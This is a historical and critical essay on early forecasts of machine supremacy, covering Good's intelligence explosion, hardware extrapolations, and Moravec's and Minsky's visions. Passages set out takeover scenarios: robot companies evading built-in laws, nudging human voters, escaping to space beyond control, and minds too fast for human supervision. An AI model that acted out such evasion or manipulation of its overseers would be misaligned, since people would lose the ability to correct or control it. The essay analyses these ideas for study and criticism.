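# Technologists who forecast machine supremacy: Moravec, Minsky, Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy, and why a research programme did not follow

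## Background: the idea of machines overtaking people, and how an idea becomes research

Between 1988 and 2005 five technologists told the public in print that machines would overtake human beings or replace them. Their subject was machine supremacy, in which machines exceed people in every important ability and also hold the deciding power. The idea was old. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, begins with Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world". Unlike Butler, a man of letters, these five were insiders, people with a recognised record of building computers, software or AI systems. Even so, almost nobody in those years was paid to find out whether they were right, or to work out what to do if they were.

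Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would be humanity's descendants. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed in his 1994 *Scientific American* essay "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" that people would replace their own brains part by part. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University but was better known for his science fiction, forecast the end of the human era in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines, predicted when machines would overtake people in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, asked his colleagues to give up certain lines of research in his 2000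 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the argument that later writers kept returning to. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His reasoning then goes in three steps:

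1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. Those machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence is soon far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because people would learn the method of control from the machine, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to keep it that way. Gizmodo observed that people who quote the passage usually leave out both this clause and the opening sentence about survival. Good thought the machine was both necessary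 and, under some conditions, dangerous, but without those lines he seems to be cheerfully predicting a life of leisure.

Step 2 follows almost directly from the definition in step 1. The doubtful parts are whether anyone can build the first such machine, and whether each generation would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, the explosion could stop. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of the baby Newton. They would then teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. He had already allowed there that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful", though he thought this unlikely. He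 also guessed a date, 1978, and by 1965 had retreated to "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without the machine, which counts against Good's timing but not against the three steps. Chalmers's much later philosophical treatment, *The Singularity*, still starts from Good's passage as the basic argument.

### Moore's law

Good's three steps do not imply a date, so forecasters turned to computer hardware, whose progress had been remarkably regular. Vinge, for instance, based his thirty-year forecast largely on that trend.

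Moore's original observation was much narrower than the use people later made of it. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should carry to minimise the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, estimated that the cheapest number was about 50 in 1965 and was doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, he based this trend on just five data points. In 1975 he slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years. By then the forecast was becoming a target that chip makers planned their work to meet, which is part of why it held.

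A forecaster could feel safe with a very rough idea of the brain because computing power was expected to grow exponentially. If it doubles every *T* years, it grows by a factor *R* in *T* × log₂*R* years, so a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. A thousandfold error in estimating what the brain does therefore moves the date of hardware parity (the point at which a computer performs as many useful operations per second as a brain) by only ten doublings, or twenty years at the slower rate of one doubling every two years.

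Larger errors in estimating the brain's computing power can move the forecast by decades. Vinge described a workshop held in August 1992 at the computer maker Thinking Machines, where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes by about 2012 and the second around 2058. Both dates are for hardware only. Moore counted components, and an engineer with enough of them would still have to work out what program to run.

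### Artificial intelligence from optimism to benchmarks

Progress in AI was far less regular than progress in chips. The field began with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, for which the Rockefeller Foundation paid $7,500. Far more money became available in 1962, when the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), opened an office for computing. According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American public spending on computing, researchers like Minsky could work for the next ten to fifteen years with hardly any regard for immediate applications. They had early successes with programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and they made bold predictions, which had become excessive claims by the time they reached the public.

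Sponsors then began to scrutinize AI research. In 1969 ARPA's computing office gave AI its own budget line, which brought interim reports and demands for tangible results. That year Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" military use. In Britain the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for his opinion of the field. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), gave a lay person's view after two months of reading and conversation. It was bleak, especially about robotics. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) traces the verdict to Lighthill's lifelong conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems, and finds that the council had given early direction to this supposedly independent report.

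Accounts differ on how deep the American cuts of the 1970s went. Technology's Stories reports that ARPA became less optimistic and started to cut AI funding as the promised machines failed to appear. The National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, though the conditions attached to it changed. The losses fell on particular lines of work. DARPA moved funds out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute badly. It also ended a speech-understanding programme that had cost $3 million a year for five years, after a quarrel over whether the systems had met their goals in a test whose details nobody had settled beforehand.

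The second downturn, in the late 1980s, was first of all the collapse of a market. Start-ups had been selling expensive computers designed to run LISP, the main programming language of AI, and cheaper general workstations put them out of business (Joy's company, Sun, was the leading maker of those workstations). Government funding had been growing. In 1983 DARPA had announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a billion dollars planned over ten years, and federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. But contractors missed their milestones, buyers began to doubt rule-based programs called expert systems, and the government turned its interest in fast computing to problems such as weather prediction. Basic research was also cut, though the sums were smaller. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, and the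 budget that later contained such work shrank from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996.

AI researchers adapted by choosing problems with measurable results. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to test the systems, and the agency later held annual evaluations using common tasks and materials. Good techniques spread fast because every group could see which ones scored best. By 1997 Dragon Systems, a company with roots in the cancelled programme of the 1970s, was selling dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. But the National Research Council noted that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of methods people tried.

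Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described the same shift from inside the field. The founders had wanted programs with a person's general ability to solve problems, but their successors built "performance programs", each expert in one small area. Nilsson hoped that the field was about to return to the general aim. Ten years later the celebrated result was still success at a single task, when a driverless car from Stanford won DARPA's prize race across the Mojave Desert in October 2005. So the five insiders were forecasting general machine intelligence when most of their colleagues had stopped working on it directly.

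### Routes into print, and into research

A claim of this kind can reach readers by several routes, and they differ in who examines it first.

| Route | Who examines it, and for what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trade book | An editor, mainly for interest and likely sales; the author usually answers for the facts | Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* |
| University-press book | Outside scholars and an academic board, for whether the work merits publication | Moravec, *Mind Children* (Harvard) |
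| Magazine essay | Editors, and at some magazines fact-checkers, for names, figures and quotations | Joy in *Wired* |
| Conference proceedings | Organisers or a programme committee; anything from a plain invitation to strict refereeing | Vinge, at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored |
| Refereed journal | Specialists whom the editor picks, for method, evidence and earlier work | None of the five men's main texts |

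The same text can take more than one of these routes. Vinge's paper appeared in a NASA conference volume in 1993 and, with slight changes, in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter. None of this checking settles a forecast. A fact-checker can confirm how many transistors a chip had in a given year, and a referee can object to a bad extrapolation, but neither can verify a claim about what machines will do in 2030.

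A research programme is much larger than the single manuscript a referee judges. It consists of a question with accepted problems, methods, funding, journals and people paid to work on it. Speech recognition is one example. In 1971 an advisory board set a definite problem (1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited number of speakers), and DARPA paid groups at several institutions to work on it. Two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, moved to Carnegie Mellon because the work was being done there, earned their doctorates on it and later founded Dragon. People were still paid to work on the problem after the programme lost its funding in 1976, because IBM and others continued the research, and the next round of government funding came with better tests.

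Research programmes don't usually start with published papers. McCarthy, Minsky and their two co-authors launched AI with a grant proposal, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Officers at the Rockefeller Foundation were sceptical but funded it. The conjecture had been through little or no peer review, but the proposal offered a list of things to try and a group of people who wanted to spend the summer working on them.

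Good was a respected statistician, and his argument appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a scholarly series from Academic Press, but five years later he was still looking for people to work on it. Muehlhauser quotes him in 1970 hoping that by 1980 "the implications and the safeguards will have been thoroughly discussed", and proposing that someone start an association to discuss them. *Mind Children*, the earliest of the five insiders' main texts, came out eight years after the date Good had hoped for.

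## Hans Moravec: robots as humanity's descendants

When *Mind Children* came out in October 1988, Hans Moravec had spent seventeen years trying to make robots navigate on their own. He grew up in Austria and Canada, tinkering with toy robots, and joined Stanford's AI laboratory in 1971. There he worked on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform that steered by television camera. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, reports that by the end of the 1970s it could cover about fifteen metres outside the laboratory before its navigation failed. Moravec then moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory. He knew in detail how badly robots worked, but he still expected them to equal people within forty years.

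In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that humans were about to hand evolution over to machines they had made, and should think of these machines as their descendants. In *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999), he repeated the thesis with a fuller timetable and said more about what would happen to humans.

### Moravec's paradox

AI's early programs proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well as a first-year college student. Around 1970, groups at MIT and Stanford gave such programs cameras and mechanical arms, but the robots needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Twenty years later, the gap was still there. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) pointed out that Carnegie Mellon had produced two chess machines that ranked among the world's hundred best players, while the best robotic systems for moving the pieces were complicated and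 unreliable. People now call this Moravec's paradox: machines can play chess, which people find hard, more easily than they can pick up a pawn, which any child can do.

Moravec explained the gap by evolution. Animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for these tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. He thought people are bad at it and never noticed because they had no competition until computers arrived. His explanation came after the fact, and a more mundane one probably accounts for some of the gap. A chess program starts with exact rules and a complete description of the board, whereas a robot has to work out what is in front of it from a noisy picture.

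He drew two conclusions. By his reckoning reasoning was only about a millionth of the problem, so anyone who wants to know how much computing the brain does should measure perception. He also expected the fastest progress towards a general mind to come from robotics, where a program has to cope with the physical world from the start. (Moravec ran a robotics laboratory, so he had an interest in believing this, but it could be true all the same.)

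### The brain's computing power, estimated from the retina

To put a date on hardware parity, Moravec needed a figure for the brain. He took it from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because physiologists understood it fairly well and because robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

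1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one reports on a small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there.
2. The retina handles about ten such images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS.

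In one line, 10⁶ × 10 × 10² × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

The figure for the retina itself is fairly reliable, because Moravec had written programs of this kind for years and others could count the instructions. The figure would be too low if the retina does something useful besides detecting edges and motion, as he acknowledged.

Scaling up by size is much shakier, since it treats one small and unusual piece of tissue as typical of the whole brain. The journal published comments on the article with Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that the retina is flat, uniform and highly optimised, while the brain's cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg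 wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but his ratio implies that it was too large. He then counted the signals that pass between columns of cells in the cortex and arrived at 10 billion MIPS.

One commentator's estimates ranged from a hundredth of Moravec's figure to a hundred times it. That ten-thousandfold range is about thirteen doublings of computing power, or thirteen years if power doubles every year and twenty-seven if it doubles every two. This is a lot of uncertainty for a forecast that gives dates, but it doesn't support the view that hardware parity is centuries away.

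Moravec defended his use of volume. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximise computation per cubic millimetre, whatever the number of cells. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computation per cubic millimetre than the rest of the brain, and that he couldn't tell which.

Moravec also checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the near-equal match supported the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if it were one three-hundredth, the same match would have supported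 an estimate ten times as large.

Moravec also raised his estimate of the computing power a human-class robot would need, from 3 million MIPS in 1993 to 30 million in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) and 100 million by 1998. He did not make his forecast date later to match, because he came to believe that computers were improving faster. In 1993 he put the rate at a thousandfold every twenty years, or one doubling every two years, and by 1998 at one doubling every twelve months. New York Press (1999) reported his figure of 500 MIPS for the computers that robotics programs were using in 1998. Going from there to 100 million MIPS takes between seventeen and eighteen doublings, and Moravec expected this to happen by the 2020s. The doublings would take until about 2016 at one a year, 2024 at one every eighteen months, and 2033 at one every two years.

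The weakest step in Moravec's argument comes after the arithmetic, when he infers that a computer with enough power will think. His evidence was the record of machine vision. A computer of 1 MIPS could track a white line, one of 100 MIPS could follow a road, and one of 1,000 MIPS could form a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. His data ended at around 10,000 MIPS, and he was extrapolating to a machine ten thousand times as powerful. Hanson, an economist, objected that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought raw speed was the obstacle there. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and results in chess or vision do not imply that faster machines will solve those problems. Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, recalled that Japan's fifth-generation computer project had promised enormous numbers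 of logical inferences per second but produced little.

Moravec answered that intelligence needs both speed and knowledge, but that speed was the limiting factor at the time. He said that nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. This is a good reason to think that they could not have succeeded with those machines, but a much weaker reason to think that they would succeed soon after getting better ones.

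### Four generations of robots

Moravec expected engineers to repeat, very roughly, the order in which animal intelligence evolved, but about ten million times as fast. In *Robot* he matched the four generations of robots to lizards, mice, monkeys and human beings. Moravec gave the dates and figures below in 1993.

| Generation | Period | MIPS | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (lizard) | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Moves about and handles objects, under fixed programs |
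| Second (mouse) | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Learns from success and failure |
| Third (monkey) | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Rehearses actions in a simulation of its surroundings |
| Fourth (human) | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 (100 million by 1998) | Reasons about the simulation, and understands language |

Suppose a kitchen robot finds part of the counter too cramped for its next step. A first-generation robot repeats its mistake until the owner changes the room or buys new software. A second-generation robot makes some false starts but usually finds a solution, because small programs inside it reward whatever worked and penalise whatever failed. A third-generation robot tries the job many times in simulation first, so it would probably succeed on its first real attempt. The owner of a fourth-generation robot only has to state a purpose.

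Factory supercomputers would do the learning for one generation of robots, and the next generation would be powerful enough to learn on board. Sales of each generation would fund the next. The earliest models would clean floors and move goods around warehouses, and the market would grow from there.

Moravec did see some danger. He expected the reward programs of a second-generation robot to interact in ways too complex to predict, and some combinations to damage the robot or endanger the people testing it. He proposed screening them in simulation first. By the fourth generation, though, the purposes an owner might state include "earn a living" and "make a smarter robot". The latter is the second step of Good's argument, in which the machine designs a better one, and about this step Moravec said only that the world would become ever stranger.

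### Competition, taxes and exile

Moravec did not expect the robots to attack anyone. In *Robot* he compared people with the marsupials of South America, which lived apart from the placental mammals of the north until the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continents. The northern animals had slightly more effective metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems, and by his account they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to people, and they would do it through prices. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford what they need to live. (Bill Joy later quoted this passage in his own essay, as a reason for alarm.)

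But Moravec thought that government interference in markets could keep people comfortable for a long time, and in 1993 he had set out how. Governments would tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Only humans would vote. The law would require every automated company to carry in its software an elaborate version of the Three Laws of Robotics, the novelist Isaac Asimov's rules to keep robots from harming people. This version might include the whole of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions. Simple modules would define the company's goals by scoring each possible outcome as good or bad, and its powerful reasoning modules would only work out how to achieve them. Other clauses would require law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue company.

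This is a proposal for controlling superhuman machines, and quite a specific one for its time. Moravec recognised that the companies "may sometimes find creative interpretations of the laws", but he thought a period of tuning would deal with this. He did not explain how people would tune a company far cleverer than they are, or how many errors they could tolerate while they learned. He also wrote that companies competing for customers would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers. He did not connect this with the problem of control, even though those customers are also the voters whose judgement the whole scheme depends on.

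The scheme would apply only on Earth. Anyone who wanted to become a machine of unlimited power would have to emigrate and give up the vote, the pension and legal standing as a human being. Companies would move their research into space to escape high taxes and to run experiments too dangerous for an inhabited planet. Once they lost touch with Earth, they would redesign themselves, and the laws built into them would matter less and less. Moravec called these former people and companies "Exes". They would be subject to natural selection, and those that fell behind would probably be eaten, with their materials and useful thoughts serving someone else's goals. He expected this to happen routinely to people who left Earth too late, and he thought that those who stayed might need a planetary defence. On his account, taxes and laws would postpone the fate of the marsupials, but he gave no reason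 to think they would prevent it.

### Joining the successors

Moravec described another option for individuals, mind uploading. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989) quotes at length his account of the operation in *Mind Children*. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon studies a thin layer of brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient then presses a button that substitutes the program for the tissue, and compares the two. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the substitution permanent, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running in a computer.

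Moravec held that a person is a pattern and survives if something else carries the same pattern. Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematical physicist, raised a good objection when he reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. The button is supposed to reassure the patient, but patients may be unable to notice the loss of a small piece of their own brain. As more tissue is removed, less of the mind is left to notice anything, so awareness could fade without the button revealing it. A perfect simulation would make the patient report that all was well whether or not awareness had faded.

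Moravec's values help explain why he was content with all this. He said he had "no loyalty to DNA", a phrase Leithauser used as a title. He described people as "uncomfortable halfbreeds", half biology and half culture, and told a reporter that he resented his bodily drives because they took so much effort to satisfy and never stayed satisfied. Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, summed up the reasoning: minds make people distinctively human, so the children of our minds are our children in the sense that matters more. On this view, the end of the biological species is like the death of a parent whose children are doing well. Moravec also believed that competition made the outcome more or less unavoidable, and that people would have a long and pleasant retirement first.

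The comparison with children is comforting only if the machines inherit something worth passing on. Moravec expected Exes to remain decent, because beings who live for ever and remember billions of others have good reason to protect their reputations. But he also expected their basic principles to evolve by natural selection, so they would stay decent only as long as decency helped them survive. Penrose raised the further possibility that, if machines can act intelligently without being conscious (a view he associated with the philosopher John Searle), humanity would be handing the planet to robots that feel nothing.

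### Getting into print

Parts of *Mind Children* began as essays around 1976, according to Zhurnaly, the website of a man who was then a graduate student and came across Moravec. He also says Moravec gladly acknowledged Vernor Vinge's influence, so the five technologists did not all reach their forecasts independently.

Before accepting the book, Harvard University Press sent the manuscript to John McCarthy, the co-founder of AI who had set up the Stanford laboratory where Moravec trained. McCarthy (1986), in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, recommended publication, mainly because the book held a large number of ideas that readers would find interesting. He found some of them convincing and others not, and said that futurism was too open-ended for the book to have a single topic. He then listed nine things to fix, including these:

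- Moravec should give fuller references, so that readers could track down other people's ideas.
- Von Neumann's name has two n's at the end, and Enrico Fermi was more than a "Manhattan Project scientist".
- The passage on computational complexity, which deals with how the work in a problem grows with its size, contained several errors.
- The science fiction story *Waldo* deserved credit for the idea of a force-amplifying hand.
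- Many of the ideas for building molecular-scale computers involved wishful thinking, and Moravec did not sufficiently acknowledge it.

McCarthy also thought that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, might have come from the Aberdeen Proving Ground, but engineers built it in Philadelphia and the army moved it there later. He found the projections of computer speed dull because they were so familiar, though he called them "not inaccurate" in his notes.

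An eminent AI researcher read the manuscript closely enough to catch a missing letter, and he asked Moravec to be franker about wishful thinking. He wrote nothing about whether the robots would be dangerous, whether they would displace people, or whether Moravec's calm about it was justified. He had answered the question a press asks its reviewers, so this was not really a lapse. But it meant the book could pass a university press's review without anyone examining its most important claim.

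Newspapers and magazines reviewed the book widely, but reviewers disagreed about what it said. Kirkus Reviews (1988) said the robots would not take over, because Moravec had opted for symbiosis. The Washington Post's reviewer called it "the most lurid book ever published by Harvard University Press". The New York Times Book Review praised it as a readable survey of robotics, in a line that the bookseller Fishpond still uses. In the New Yorker, Leithauser found it thought-provoking on every page, but complained that Moravec assumed minds are machines and gave too little space to how the change would affect people. Owen (1989) and Erdt (1989) reviewed it for two specialist journals, *Robotica* and *Computers and the Humanities* respectively. The book was later translated into six languages. The German edition's subtitle described a race between human and artificial intelligence, and the French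 edition was titled *Une vie après la vie* ("a life after life").

Penrose repeated McCarthy's complaint about wishful thinking more strongly. He mainly objected that Moravec did not show readers where established science stopped and wild speculation began. He was also alarmed by the "equanimity" with which Moravec contemplated the loss of human control. He conceded that if thinking is nothing but computation, people would eventually have to face something like Moravec's picture, even if forty years was too short. But he rejected that conclusion because he denied that thinking is computation.

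That turned the dispute into one about the nature of mind. Moravec reviewed Penrose's next book on the subject for the journal *Psyche*, in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995). In *Robot* he answered a list of objections to machine intelligence, modelled on a famous paper by Alan Turing. One objection was that thinking machines are impossible because the consequences would be too dreadful. Moravec was right to reject this, since dreadful consequences don't make something impossible. But the consequences came up mostly as part of this mistaken argument, which defenders of AI then corrected, and hardly anyone treated them as a problem to work on.

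*Robot* had trouble reaching readers. Easton (1997), in *Moravec's Mind Age*, recalls that Moravec had sent him the manuscript of a sequel, *Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots*, to review in the science fiction magazine *Analog*. Easton shelved his review when Bantam, a trade publisher, cancelled the book. He did not say why Bantam withdrew. Oxford University Press eventually published the book as *Robot*, and Easton ran nearly the same review in 1999. If the academic world had simply shut Moravec out, one would not expect a university press to take up a book that a commercial publisher had dropped.

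### Two kinds of work

Moravec's technical research faced more demanding scrutiny. In the 1980s his laboratory worked out how a robot can make a reliable map from unreliable sensors. The method divides the surroundings into a grid of cells. Each sensor reading adds a little evidence that particular cells are empty or occupied, and over many readings the errors tend to cancel out. Other roboticists could test the method by checking whether their own robots got lost. Many adopted it, and Moravec spent the 1990s extending it to three dimensions.

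Nobody could test a forecast for 2040 in that way, but Moravec could have argued it more carefully. Hanson complained that the 1998 article did not try to anticipate objections and read like a chapter from a popular book, which Moravec cheerfully agreed it was. "I'm better at making up ideas than fighting for them," he replied, and he was happy to leave defending them to people who enjoyed it more.

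He did not campaign for money either, and his view of progress gave him little reason to. In a simple model he sketched for Hanson, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI arrives when each researcher can afford a powerful enough machine. Doubling the computing budget per researcher brings that date forward by one year, and multiplying it by a hundred brings it forward by about seven. Moravec preferred to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". He hoped that firms selling utility robots would soon invest more than any government. He left it to the voters of the next century to decide on the laws that were supposed to keep those robots working for people.

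## Marvin Minsky: replacing the brain part by part

Marvin Minsky reached much the same conclusion as Moravec six years later, but he started from the way the human body wears out rather than from robots. He had the highest standing in AI of the five technologists and was the only one to win the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. According to the Museum of the Moving Image's *Marvin Minsky and HAL 9000*, he won the 1969 award, co-founded MIT's AI laboratory and advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

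In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) argued that people would repair their bodies, then improve their brains, and eventually replace both. Scientific American printed the answer, "Yes", directly beneath the title.

### From worn-out bodies to new brains

By the estimates Minsky used, the average life had lengthened from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, yet the longest lives still ended near 115. He blamed natural selection, which does little for people once they have raised their young. Curing one disease after another would not remove the limit, because cells make random mistakes in thousands of chemical processes and the body has no master plan to check them against. A computer can keep a spare copy of its most important programs and compare the two. Minsky supposed that animals never evolved this because a species that corrected every error would stop mutating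 and could no longer adapt. (This is doubtful, since a body could repair its own tissues and still pass on mutations through eggs and sperm.)

Engineers can replace most organs, at least in principle, because hearts work as pumps, muscles as motors and bones as beams. But a brain transplant would destroy the knowledge that makes a person who they are. Minsky thought surgeons could replace small parts of a brain, because it probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places and forms, and the remaining parts could retrain the replacement.

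Minsky thought repair would not be enough. He saw no sign that people were getting wiser, and he doubted that Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes. He wrote that even the best prodigies learn no more than twice as fast as everyone else. People with longer lives would therefore want more capable brains. He imagined connecting new devices through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain. As researchers found out what each of the brain's hundreds of regions does, they would extend that region and eventually replace it, until people had turned themselves into machines.

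A replacement brain would have to reproduce the synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells affect one another, but Minsky argued that engineers could leave out most of the detail. Each system in the body has evolved to be unaffected by nearly everything that happens inside the smaller systems it depends on, so a copy only needs to reproduce each part's important effects on the others. Nanotechnology, which aims to build things by placing individual atoms, would supply the parts. A million machines that each made a thousand parts a second would produce a trillion parts in about seventeen minutes. If one such machine could copy itself in a week, and the copies did the same, there would be a billion after thirty weeks.

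Minsky's arithmetic is fine. Elsewhere in the essay he gave the brain a hundred trillion synapses, which would occupy the same million machines for 28 hours, and a day's delay hardly matters. But the machines did not exist. Nobody knew which effects of a synapse are important either, and finding out is probably most of the work.

### Two bits a second

Minsky also asked how much a person knows. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and then took memory tests. Over any extended period, nobody learned and kept more than about 2 bits per second, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Someone who kept this up for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would accumulate

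2 × 43,200 × 365 × 100 ≈ 3.2 billion bits.

Minsky rounded this to three billion bits, which would have fitted on a compact disc in 1994. He added that memorising Shakespeare, at 130 million bits, would take at least four years. His bit count looks too high. The plays and poems come to roughly five million characters, or 40 million bits as computers usually store text, which would take about fifteen months to memorise at Landauer's rate.

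If Landauer was right, storage is no obstacle to building a mind that knows as much as a person. But he based his rate on tests of what people could recall or recognise. Minsky admitted that nobody had a good estimate for skills such as painting or skiing, and said only that he saw no reason why they should need more storage.

Landauer's lifetime total of three billion bits also doesn't show how much data a copy of the brain would need. At just one bit per synapse, a copy would take a hundred trillion bits, more than thirty thousand times his total. A disc holding those three billion bits would contain what somebody had learned, but nothing that could use it or learn more.

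Minsky also thought engineers could design minds that think a million times faster than people, because events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells. Such a mind would experience a subjective year in about 31.6 seconds and about 114 years in an hour.

Fast components don't guarantee a fast mind, because a brain's synapses work at the same time, while an ordinary computer in 1994 did only a few things at once, though very quickly. By Moravec's count, a computer that matched the brain's computing power would run a mind at normal speed, and running it a million times faster would take another twenty doublings of computing power. Minsky instead assumed a machine with a tiny, fast device in place of every synapse. Such a machine could conceivably run a mind a million times faster, though he did not discuss what might slow it down, such as heat or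 the time signals take to travel.

If Minsky was right about the speed, the ten seconds a human supervisor took to read a warning would be almost four months of the machine's time, and a twelve-hour absence would be more than thirteen centuries. Minsky presented the speed as an attraction and did not mention supervision.

### "Us" and "them"

Minsky said that people would become machines, and then asked whether machines would replace people. He answered that thinking in terms of "us" and "them" made little sense, and that he preferred Moravec's phrase "mind children".

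This reassurance works for a person who has replaced one part of the brain after another and still has the same memories and friends. But the same essay also describes new minds that engineers design from scratch, with whatever knowledge and speed they choose. No one becomes such a mind, and calling it a child does not establish whether it will care about people. Minsky moved between the two cases without marking the change, so the reassurance seems to apply to both when it fits only the first.

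In an interview in May 1993, Minsky said he would love to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when playing, but decided that this was impossible because he would need all of Ma's memories, and by then he would no longer be Minsky. Someone who had enough of their brain replaced could also stop being the same person.

Minsky saw that somebody would have to decide what our mind-children should know, how many there should be, and "who should decide their attributes." He thought no popular ethical system was adequate for these questions, and he left them open. He also remarked that people must take care with anything that can reproduce itself, including themselves. The essay does not propose a way to find out how to give a designed mind the attributes its makers chose, or how to correct it if they failed.

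Minsky tried his ideas on several audiences, and at least three quarters of the people seemed to think that human lives were already too long. But his scientist friends wanted centuries more to solve problems. He worried that so many people were resigned to dying, and wondered whether they might be dangerous because they had so little to lose.

### What he had said before

Minsky had thought about how to control intelligent machines. His 1960 survey "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" helped to define the field. Its opening, reprinted on the website Afflictor, imagines a visitor to Earth who hears that people must restrain computers "lest they overwhelm us by might, persuasion", or by revealing terrible truths. The visitor also hears that computers are hopelessly literal and dull. Minsky thought the few programs then running were enough to justify deep concern, because intelligent machines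 might well dominate the era ahead. He then wrote that his purpose was "not to guess about what the future may bring", and turned to methods.

He did guess elsewhere, saying in 1961 that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime" and writing in 1967 that the problem of AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016). *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted him as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence "in from three to eight years". The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon be beyond measuring.

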